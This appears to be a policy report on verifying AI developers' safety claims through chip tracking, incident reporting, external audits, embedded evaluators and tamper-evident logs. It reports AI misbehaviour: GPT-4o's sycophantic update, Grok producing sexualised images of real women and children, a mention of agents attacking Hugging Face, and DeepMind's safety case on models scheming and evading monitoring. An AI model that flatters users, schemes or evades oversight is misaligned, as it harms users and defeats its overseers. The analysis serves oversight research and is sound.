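Inspectors would begin by making a register of chips. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start at once if governments allowed the visits. A less intrusive option is to locate each chip roughly from a distance. Servers around the world would send it signals, and the delay in its reply would limit how far away it could be. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could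 fake its location. Scher and Thiergart consider following chips from the factory more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make the chips.

The next step is a record of workloads, in which the operator declares what its chips did and for how long. The operator must show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. In the example above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and 676,000 chips supply 487 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator would have to account for 98.6 per cent of its chip time to rule out such a run, but only 29 per cent to rule out a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Workload records are therefore much better suited to a high threshold than to the EU's.

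The operator writes these records, so somebody else has to test them, for example by re-running parts of a declared training run and checking whether the results match. If 50 of a log's 1,000 segments are false, an inspector who re-runs 60 at random has a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one false segment. If only ten are false, the chance falls to 46 per cent. Re-running can show that a declared job is genuine, but it cannot find a job that the operator left out, so the inspector also needs the count of chips and hours.

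Re-running also requires the model's code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak them, and call this "a tall order". Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from outside, for example by its pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if the operator tries to disguise the work, but easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code. Large batteries make the pattern harder to read from the power supply. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 2 has 1,377 of them, partly to cover changes in the chips' demand.

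Limiting the connections between chips looks more practical to Scher and Thiergart. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. An inspector could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict the group's connection to everything else. The chips could still serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access for inspectors.

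They also describe adding a secure processor to each chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared workload. They estimate that one version could be ready in under two years. But they judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, and that better techniques for spreading training across many sites would weaken several of them. If many small sites with 5,000 chips each can work as one system, inspectors have to watch small sites too.

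International nuclear inspection offers a partial model for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and argues that the system works because the agency compares three kinds of information: what governments declare, what inspectors collect, and what analysts gather from outside sources such as news reports and scientific papers. AI developers already publish some figures, and groups such as Epoch collect outside evidence, but no body has the power to inspect every large data centre.

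The IAEA's central calculation is a material balance. A plant lists its uranium and plutonium by type, quantity and location, and the agency compares the list with what inspectors find, since any missing material must still be somewhere. This method would work quite well for chips, which inspectors can also count, but not for compute, because a finished calculation leaves nothing in the chip to weigh. Nuclear safeguards track only where material went, so a country can pass every inspection while running a reactor dangerously.

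Krawec rates a hardware inventory for AI as low in feasibility for now, because no central authority exists to demand one. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. She gives her highest rating to a public database of outside evidence about AI models and hardware, which researchers could build without the consent of any government or developer. The database could include chip shipping records, which would improve estimates of what each site can do, but the developer's own logs would still be the main record of what the chips did.

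## Incident reports from users, developers and employees

A model's answer to a customer's question goes from a data centre to the customer. Once the customer saves a copy on a phone or laptop, the developer can't delete that copy.

Unlike a system card, a user's screenshot is outside the developer's control, but the user can alter the words on the web page before taking it. Some users have a grudge or want attention. Entering the same prompt again may not reproduce the answer, because a model picks its words partly at random and its answer may depend on the earlier conversation or on a version that the developer has since replaced. If a fault appears in one answer out of 100, someone checking an honest report would need about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

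A fault is much harder to dismiss when many people who don't know each other report it, although they may have read each other's posts. In 2025, user complaints exposed faults at OpenAI and Anthropic that the companies' own tests had missed.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model's answers sycophantic, meaning too flattering or agreeable. They praised weak ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

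According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's checks before releasing a model update included no test for sycophancy. The results of the tests it did run generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and the users' response and released the update. It later called that decision wrong.

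Users therefore supplied both the false reassurance and the correction. Users may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them, and OpenAI thinks that adding these ratings to the model's training probably made the problem worse. Strangers who read the same answer in a public post can judge it more coolly because it does not flatter them. OpenAI says it studied early usage and feedback over the weekend before acting, but its account does not separate the effect of the public posts from that of its own data.

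The posts could establish that the fault existed, but not how many people it affected. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so complaints from 5,000 different people would have represented only one user in 100,000. Only OpenAI had the conversations needed to count the people affected, and its explanation does not include a count. OpenAI promised to test later updates for sycophancy, which would give it an indicator it lacked in April, but it would again design, run and report the tests itself.

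### Why Anthropic's tests missed a decline in Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed this to three bugs in the systems that run the model. From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one request misrouted. Another bug could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third sometimes made the model drop the most probable next word.

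Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, because the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read the relevant conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

A test can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose a model normally passes 80 per cent of 200 test questions, and a request that goes to the wrong server is 20 percentage points less likely to pass. With 0.8 per cent of requests affected, the expected score falls by 0.16 points. With 16 per cent affected, it falls by 3.2 points, slightly more than the score's standard error of 2.8. A test run on a separate system would show no fall. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

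The people who complained were right that quality had declined, but they could not establish the cause. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and users cannot confirm or refute that from a collection of bad answers. The percentages also come from Anthropic's own logs. The company had little reason to exaggerate them, since they describe its own failure, but customers cannot check whether the figure for the worst hour was 16 per cent or 25.

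Something similar happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the faults users described. One cause was a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. Another was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests found a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation. The third was deliberate, as Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March to reduce waiting times. Anthropic had told users about this change, and reversed it in April after they objected.

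### How outsiders counted Grok's images

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could count the bad answers in these cases, because the conversations were private. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, also answers in public on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results. xAI owns X, so it controlled the original posts but not the copies that other people collected.

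Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported the New York Times's count of images made by Grok. An analytics company that collects posts from X supplied the total of 4.4 million images in nine days. The journalists ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

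The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It found 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to about 4.6 million images, this gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

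Two other researchers had published figures earlier. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) examined images for the research group AI Forensics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
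| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Random sample of 20,000 | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, collected without filtering by content | 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour, sexually suggestive or undressing someone |

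CCDH gave both totals down to the last image, which is more precise than its sample allows. The margin of error for the larger one, with 95 per cent confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0066

or about 0.7 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children depends on only 101 images, so its range is much wider in proportion, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

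These ranges account only for sampling error. CCDH's analysis relied partly on AI, and even a low error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare category. If the analysis had mistaken adults for children in one in 200 of the sample's 12,894 sexualised images of adults, it would have added 64 false cases, unless a person checked them. Mistaking children for adults would hide real cases. Bouchaud examined the images of apparent minors by hand and found 30 of his 20,000 images showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, less than a third of CCDH's share. The two samples covered different days and used different definitions, so neither figure refutes the other, but the true number could easily lie outside the range of 19,000 to 28,000.

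People then cited the figures for claims that went beyond what had been counted. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which presents an estimate as a minimum and treats a category that included swimwear as a legal one. Musk, in turn, denied something CCDH had not specifically counted. He said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors, according to Firstpost's *Musk claims he was unaware X chatbot Grok generated explicit images* (2026), but CCDH had counted sexualised images, whether or not the person was naked. His statement is still hard to reconcile with Bouchaud's evidence, which includes an explicitly sexual request about a teenager's photograph that Grok carried out.

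It is unclear whether xAI had run any test that could have warned it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks and submitted a report before it added Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom has used its legal powers to get information from X about its risk assessment and moderation, but by October 2026 it had not decided whether X had broken the law.

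The outside counts also cover only what Grok posts publicly. On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Conger and colleagues noted that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private, so some of the fall may reflect users moving to where outsiders could not count the images. Groups that collect the public posts also risk being sued. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for gathering data from X, and although a court dismissed the case, his appeal was still pending in January.

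### Databases built from news stories

Most harmful outputs never appear in public, so any record of AI failures depends on somebody reporting them. The publicly searchable AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both draw heavily on press coverage. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the database held more than 2,000 reports, but covered only tangible harm from AI systems already in use and left out near misses and weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

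The number of entries in a database is a poor measure of harm. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is one entry but covers around 3 million images. Its AI-written summary describes all of them as non-consensual, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate classified the images by pose, clothing and similar features and did not try to establish consent.

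Journalists also prefer new stories, so a kind of dangerous advice that gets dozens of articles when a chatbot first gives it may get none by the hundredth case. A database built from news reports is useful for learning how AI systems fail, and a developer could use it to design better tests. But its yearly total depends on what editors find interesting as well as on how models behave.

### What California and the EU require developers to report

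A legal duty to report could cover events that no journalist hears about. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
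- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The law adds a fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

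Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). CounselStack says the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can use the same channel, so a victim could report an incident that the developer had omitted.

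This trigger is too narrow for most of the events that have worried people so far. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The GPT-4o update would also have been hard to fit under any of the four headings. OpenAI itself has asked California to widen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would bring in near misses.

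California had no official total of incidents to publish by late 2026. The Office of Emergency Services will issue yearly summaries from 2027, but these will be anonymized and aggregated, whereas licensee event reports name the nuclear plant. If a summary lists four incidents, a victim will not be able to tell whether its own case is among them.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act suggests first reports within two to 15 days, depending on the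 kind of harm.

In both places, the reporting period begins when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that rarely reads its logs will discover few incidents and face few deadlines. Reactor licensees also have 60 days from discovery to report, but operators cannot miss a reactor shutdown.

### What an employee can add

An employee may be the only person able to contradict a developer about something that happened entirely inside the company. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update noticed the problem before any user did. The public knows about these testers because OpenAI chose to mention them. Otherwise, one of them would have had to speak up. At Shika, an employee confessed only after the company asked its staff.

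SB 53 is meant to make such disclosures less dangerous. According to McGuireWoods, the law protects whistleblowers at the companies it covers and requires developers to maintain internal reporting processes. It mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something just as alarming might have to rely on California's more general employment law.

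A disclosure can direct an investigator to a particular file or message, which may be separate from the records behind the safety report. But disclosures are a poor basis for a regular indicator, because a quarter without any may mean that nothing happened, that the staff were afraid, or that the people who knew owned shares that would lose value. Each employee also sees only part of a large company, so they can credibly say that a test took place and that its result went unpublished, but probably not how often this has happened.

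The table compares these sources with licensee event reports.

| Source | Defined trigger | Known amount of use | Who would notice an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee event report | Yes, in federal regulations | Yes, critical hours | Resident inspectors, and often the grid operator |
| SB 53 report | Yes, but narrow | No | A victim, if it can identify the model |
| EU serious-incident report | Yes, and broader | No | A victim, if it can identify the model |
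| News-based database | Set by the database's editors | No | Readers who know of a missing case |
| User complaints | No | No | Nobody |
| Employee disclosure | Only for legal protection | No | Other employees |

### Why more reports can come from a safer model

Legislators could widen a trigger by amending a law. The missing figures for use are harder to supply, and without them a change in the number of reports is almost impossible to interpret. The number of reports is the product of three things:

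reports = conversations × share with a harmful answer × share of those that somebody reports

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in March, one in 10,000 contains a harmful answer, and users report 1 per cent of those 10,000 harmful answers. The developer or a regulator receives 100 reports. In April, conversations double to 200 million. The developer has improved the model, so only one conversation in 20,000 contains a harmful answer, but a television programme about chatbots has made users three times as likely to report one. There are still 10,000 harmful answers, but users now report 3 per cent of them, or 300. Reports have tripled, although the share of conversations containing a harmful answer has halved.

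Report counts can also hide a decline in safety. If use stays the same but users tire of complaining and report 0.25 per cent of harmful outputs instead of 1 per cent, the harmful share could double without any increase in reports. The first complaints Anthropic received in August 2025 were hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback for a similar reason.

Dividing incident counts by use is not always right either. The rate is the better guide to how a model behaves, but the total is more useful for judging how many people it has hurt. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature and 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. If 41 per cent had been sexualised images of women in both periods, their number would have risen from about 128,000 to 1.8 million, but a regulator who looked only at the rate would have seen no change.

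Developers know how many conversations they handle but publish only partial figures. OpenAI gave its number of weekly users, who may each have one conversation or a hundred, and Anthropic gave the percentage of requests affected but not the number of requests. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their cloud services and charge for its use, so they should have their own count of that part of Claude's traffic, much as a grid operator has its own record of a plant's output. Conversations in a developer's own app don't pass through a reseller that would keep such a count.

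Nobody knows what share of harmful answers users report, but researchers could ask a panel of users to donate their conversations and estimate the rate of harm directly. If 10,000 people each gave 100 conversations, a harmful share of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. CCDH did something similar with a random sample of public posts. Volunteers may not be typical users, and they would probably hold back their most private conversations, where a sycophantic model could do the most damage.

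## Auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

A regulator or a developer can arrange for outsiders to inspect the company at set times, whereas nobody can schedule an employee's disclosure. A developer can also set up its computers to keep records that the developer cannot later change. Both methods create evidence that the work itself would not leave. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outsiders in on a small scale, largely on terms the companies set.

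### What each AI Assurance Level adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such access. It proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's books. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which test AI models and could get more work if developers adopted the plan.

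An auditor would see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its compute between projects, and records of how the company makes decisions. The auditor would also interview staff. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm without being released and a good model can still be badly supervised.

Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

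| Level | What it adds | What the auditor still assumes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A check of a particular system | That most of the information from the company is accurate | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and a view of the whole company | Less, but still that the company is not hiding records | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions about systems, procedures and risks | That the company is not carrying out a sophisticated deception | Not yet feasible |
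| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that matters | Very little | Not yet feasible |

If the hypothetical developer runs a test five times and publishes the lowest failure rate, an AAL-1 auditor might recalculate the score from the published run's files and find it correct. An AAL-2 auditor could ask for a list of all runs and question the staff, which would expose a careless team but not a company that had removed four runs from the list. An AAL-4 auditor would need a list that the company could not have edited. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not meet that standard because OpenAI supplied both sets of records that the investigators compared.

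Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. A developer may alter a model or its safeguards within days of an audit, so a report that was accurate in March could mislead a customer in April.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders without access to a company can also examine its reasoning if it publishes a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend.

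According to DeepMind, a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation, such as how its developer trains and monitors it. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If a misaligned model does need both, showing that it lacks either one is enough to rule out such harm.

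*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case. They worked from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning and releasing its tests, but they found a weakness in its claim about stealth. DeepMind had supported that claim by arguing that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of evidence for this argument and cited two accidents in response. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million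 orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Both accidents began with a single change that passed through normal controls and did its damage before anyone could react. A model that needs only one such change may not need exceptional stealth, so the objection is good. The examples are imperfect, though, because neither accident involved scheming, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers used as one measure of severe harm.

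DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own measure. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", but they did not know whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They could not establish whether Google had used the safety case when it decided to release the model, or see any of the hazard analysis that would normally support a safety case.

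The reviewers found the gap in the argument without any confidential files, which is a good reason for developers to publish their safety cases. But to confirm that a test produced the result the argument cites, somebody has to repeat the test or see the original records.

### Who the embedded evaluators are

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for wanting them: outsiders had usually tested a model's final version shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

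*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, with evaluators publishing detailed reports at least every three months, but the arrangements made so far are more limited.

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic has promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but in October it was still working out what they could see and how they would report it.

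Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

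- Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) and to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour after training.
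- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work therefore looks more like consulting than auditing, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. The pilot was to last six weeks from early December. Transluce staff would see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce could ask for more, and would publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It would take no payment, though OpenAI would cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

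Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI decides which employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

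By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would also be less expansive than METR had proposed. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within the chosen run. He welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

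### Who decides what the public reads

OpenAI and Anthropic had both said in September that evaluators should control their own findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block the first report by an embedded evaluator it is paying.

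Under the November agreements, OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo says that OpenAI may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and both groups can tell readers how the cuts affected their conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

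A more serious restriction prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its published report would therefore contain nothing about a model like the unreleased one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will read them, but the committee is part of the same organisation.

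Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

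### How resident inspectors differ

US reactor rules have given inspectors a version of employee-level access for decades. Under 10 CFR 50.70, a licensee must give the NRC's resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, and its staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived. Another rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids a licensee from punishing employees for giving information to the NRC.

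| | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic and Faculty | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | The evaluator, with OpenAI's approval in Transluce's case | Anthropic chose the firm | The NRC |
| What they may inspect | Agreed models, records and staff | Promised as comparable to an employee's access | The plant, its records and its staff |
| Who pays | Transluce pays its own staff; OpenAI provides computing | Anthropic | The NRC, largely from fees that licensees must pay |
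| How long they stay | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Not settled in October | Permanent posts |
| Who controls publication | The evaluator, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Possibly Anthropic | The NRC |

Reactor companies also pay for most of their own inspection, so the source of the money matters less than who can withhold it. A licensee cannot reduce its fees because it disliked a report or ask the NRC for a friendlier inspector. The NRC, not the licensee, decides which information to keep secret, such as security details and trade secrets.

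AI evaluators have one advantage over resident inspectors at nuclear plants. With a model and enough computing time, they can run thousands of new tests, whereas an inspector normally sees a diesel generator run only when the plant tests it. Evaluators lose much of this advantage if the developer chooses which version of the model they get.

### Voluntary promises and binding laws

In the White House accord of 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot penalise a company that chooses a weak auditor or none.

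Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Auditors will often be asking about events from months earlier, so the value of the audit depends heavily on which records the developer has kept. California's registry of AI auditors addresses a separate problem, which is that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. A public list helps customers check who carried out an audit, but it does not by itself require developers to hire from it.

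The EU has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can appoint independent experts to test a model and can demand access to it, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers therefore no longer decide who examines their models or what the examiners see. But the Commission uses these powers case by case and keeps no permanent inspectors at AI companies.

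A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose records. In November, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. In a case like this, the state can normally demand any relevant files the company still has, although they may not become public.

### Logs that the developer cannot quietly edit

An append-only log is a list that a computer can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry without leaving a trace. It relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard formula calculates from files of any size. Changing one letter in a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash.

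A developer could use such a log for its safety tests as follows:

1. Before a test starts, the software writes an entry with the time, the settings and the hashes of the model and the test.
2. When the test ends, the software adds the score and a hash of the full transcripts.
3. Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so a change to entry 500 alters the hash of every later entry.
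4. Once an hour, the developer sends the newest hash to several outside organisations, such as a regulator, a university and a rival company.
5. An auditor later reads the log, recalculates the hashes and compares them with those that the outsiders hold.

The fourth step matters most because, without it, the developer could delete an entry, recalculate all the later hashes in seconds and show the auditor a consistent log. Once outsiders hold the old hash, the new one will not match it. Outsiders should also compare the hashes they receive, in case the developer keeps two logs and sends different hashes to different people.

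Web browsers already depend on similar logs. The companies that certify the identity of websites record their certificates in public append-only logs, so that a site's owner can discover certificates issued in its name by mistake or fraud.

If the developer logs all five test runs and then deletes four, the auditor would find that the hashes no longer match. If the developer leaves the log intact but publishes only the lowest score, the auditor would see the other four. A log would also have shown how OpenAI handled its misconfigured HealthBench runs, because it would contain both the original and the corrected results. An auditor with several years of entries could check whether a company repeats disappointing tests more often than pleasing ones.

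A developer can safely send the hashes to a rival because they reveal nothing about the tests. The developer can also prove that one entry is in the log without showing the rest. If the log arranges its hashes in a tree, with each hash combining the two below it, the proof for one entry among a million needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The log is like the driver's odometer photograph in the delivery van example, except that outsiders receive only a hash. They can prove a record has changed but cannot read it, so the developer could still refuse to show the log or claim to have lost it. A law would have to require disclosure, or the developer would have to leave an encrypted copy with somebody else.

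An employee could also test the model on another computer and log only the official attempt, so the log would not show every run. Comparing the log with the company's total chip use would not help much. A test of 200 prompts might use eight chips for an hour. Those eight chip-hours would be about one part in 60 million of the 487 million chip-hours that the 676,000 chips in the earlier example supply in a month.

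### Proof of which model took which test

A log also records whatever the developer's software writes, true or false. If an entry names the wrong model, hashing it preserves the mistake. An attested evaluation addresses this by having the chip identify the model.

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. The developer loads the model there, and the auditor supplies the test in encrypted form. Before the test begins, the chip calculates a hash of everything in the sealed area. At the end, it uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement, called an attestation, that links the hash to the score. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

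The auditor can test the model without receiving it or showing the developer the questions. ARC Prize would then need to trust the chip, rather than trusting developers not to train on its puzzles as it has to now.

Attestation would have exposed at least two of the discrepancies in the earlier cases. The hash of Meta's experimental Llama 4 model would not have matched that of the downloadable version. The hash of the grading program would have shown that Anthropic's BenchCAD runs used the old version. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, the servers that answer customers would also have to attest which model they run, because the developer could otherwise test one version and sell another.

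An attestation does not show how many runs the developer made. All five runs in the example could have valid attestations, and the developer could still publish only the best one. The auditor can prevent this by issuing a new code for each run and having the chip include that code in its signed statement. If the auditor has issued five codes and received one result, four results are missing.

The table compares both methods with an evaluator who works inside the company.

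| Problem | Log with outside hashes | Attested evaluation | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer deletes a logged run | Detects it | Only if the auditor issued a code for the run | Might learn of it from staff or other files |
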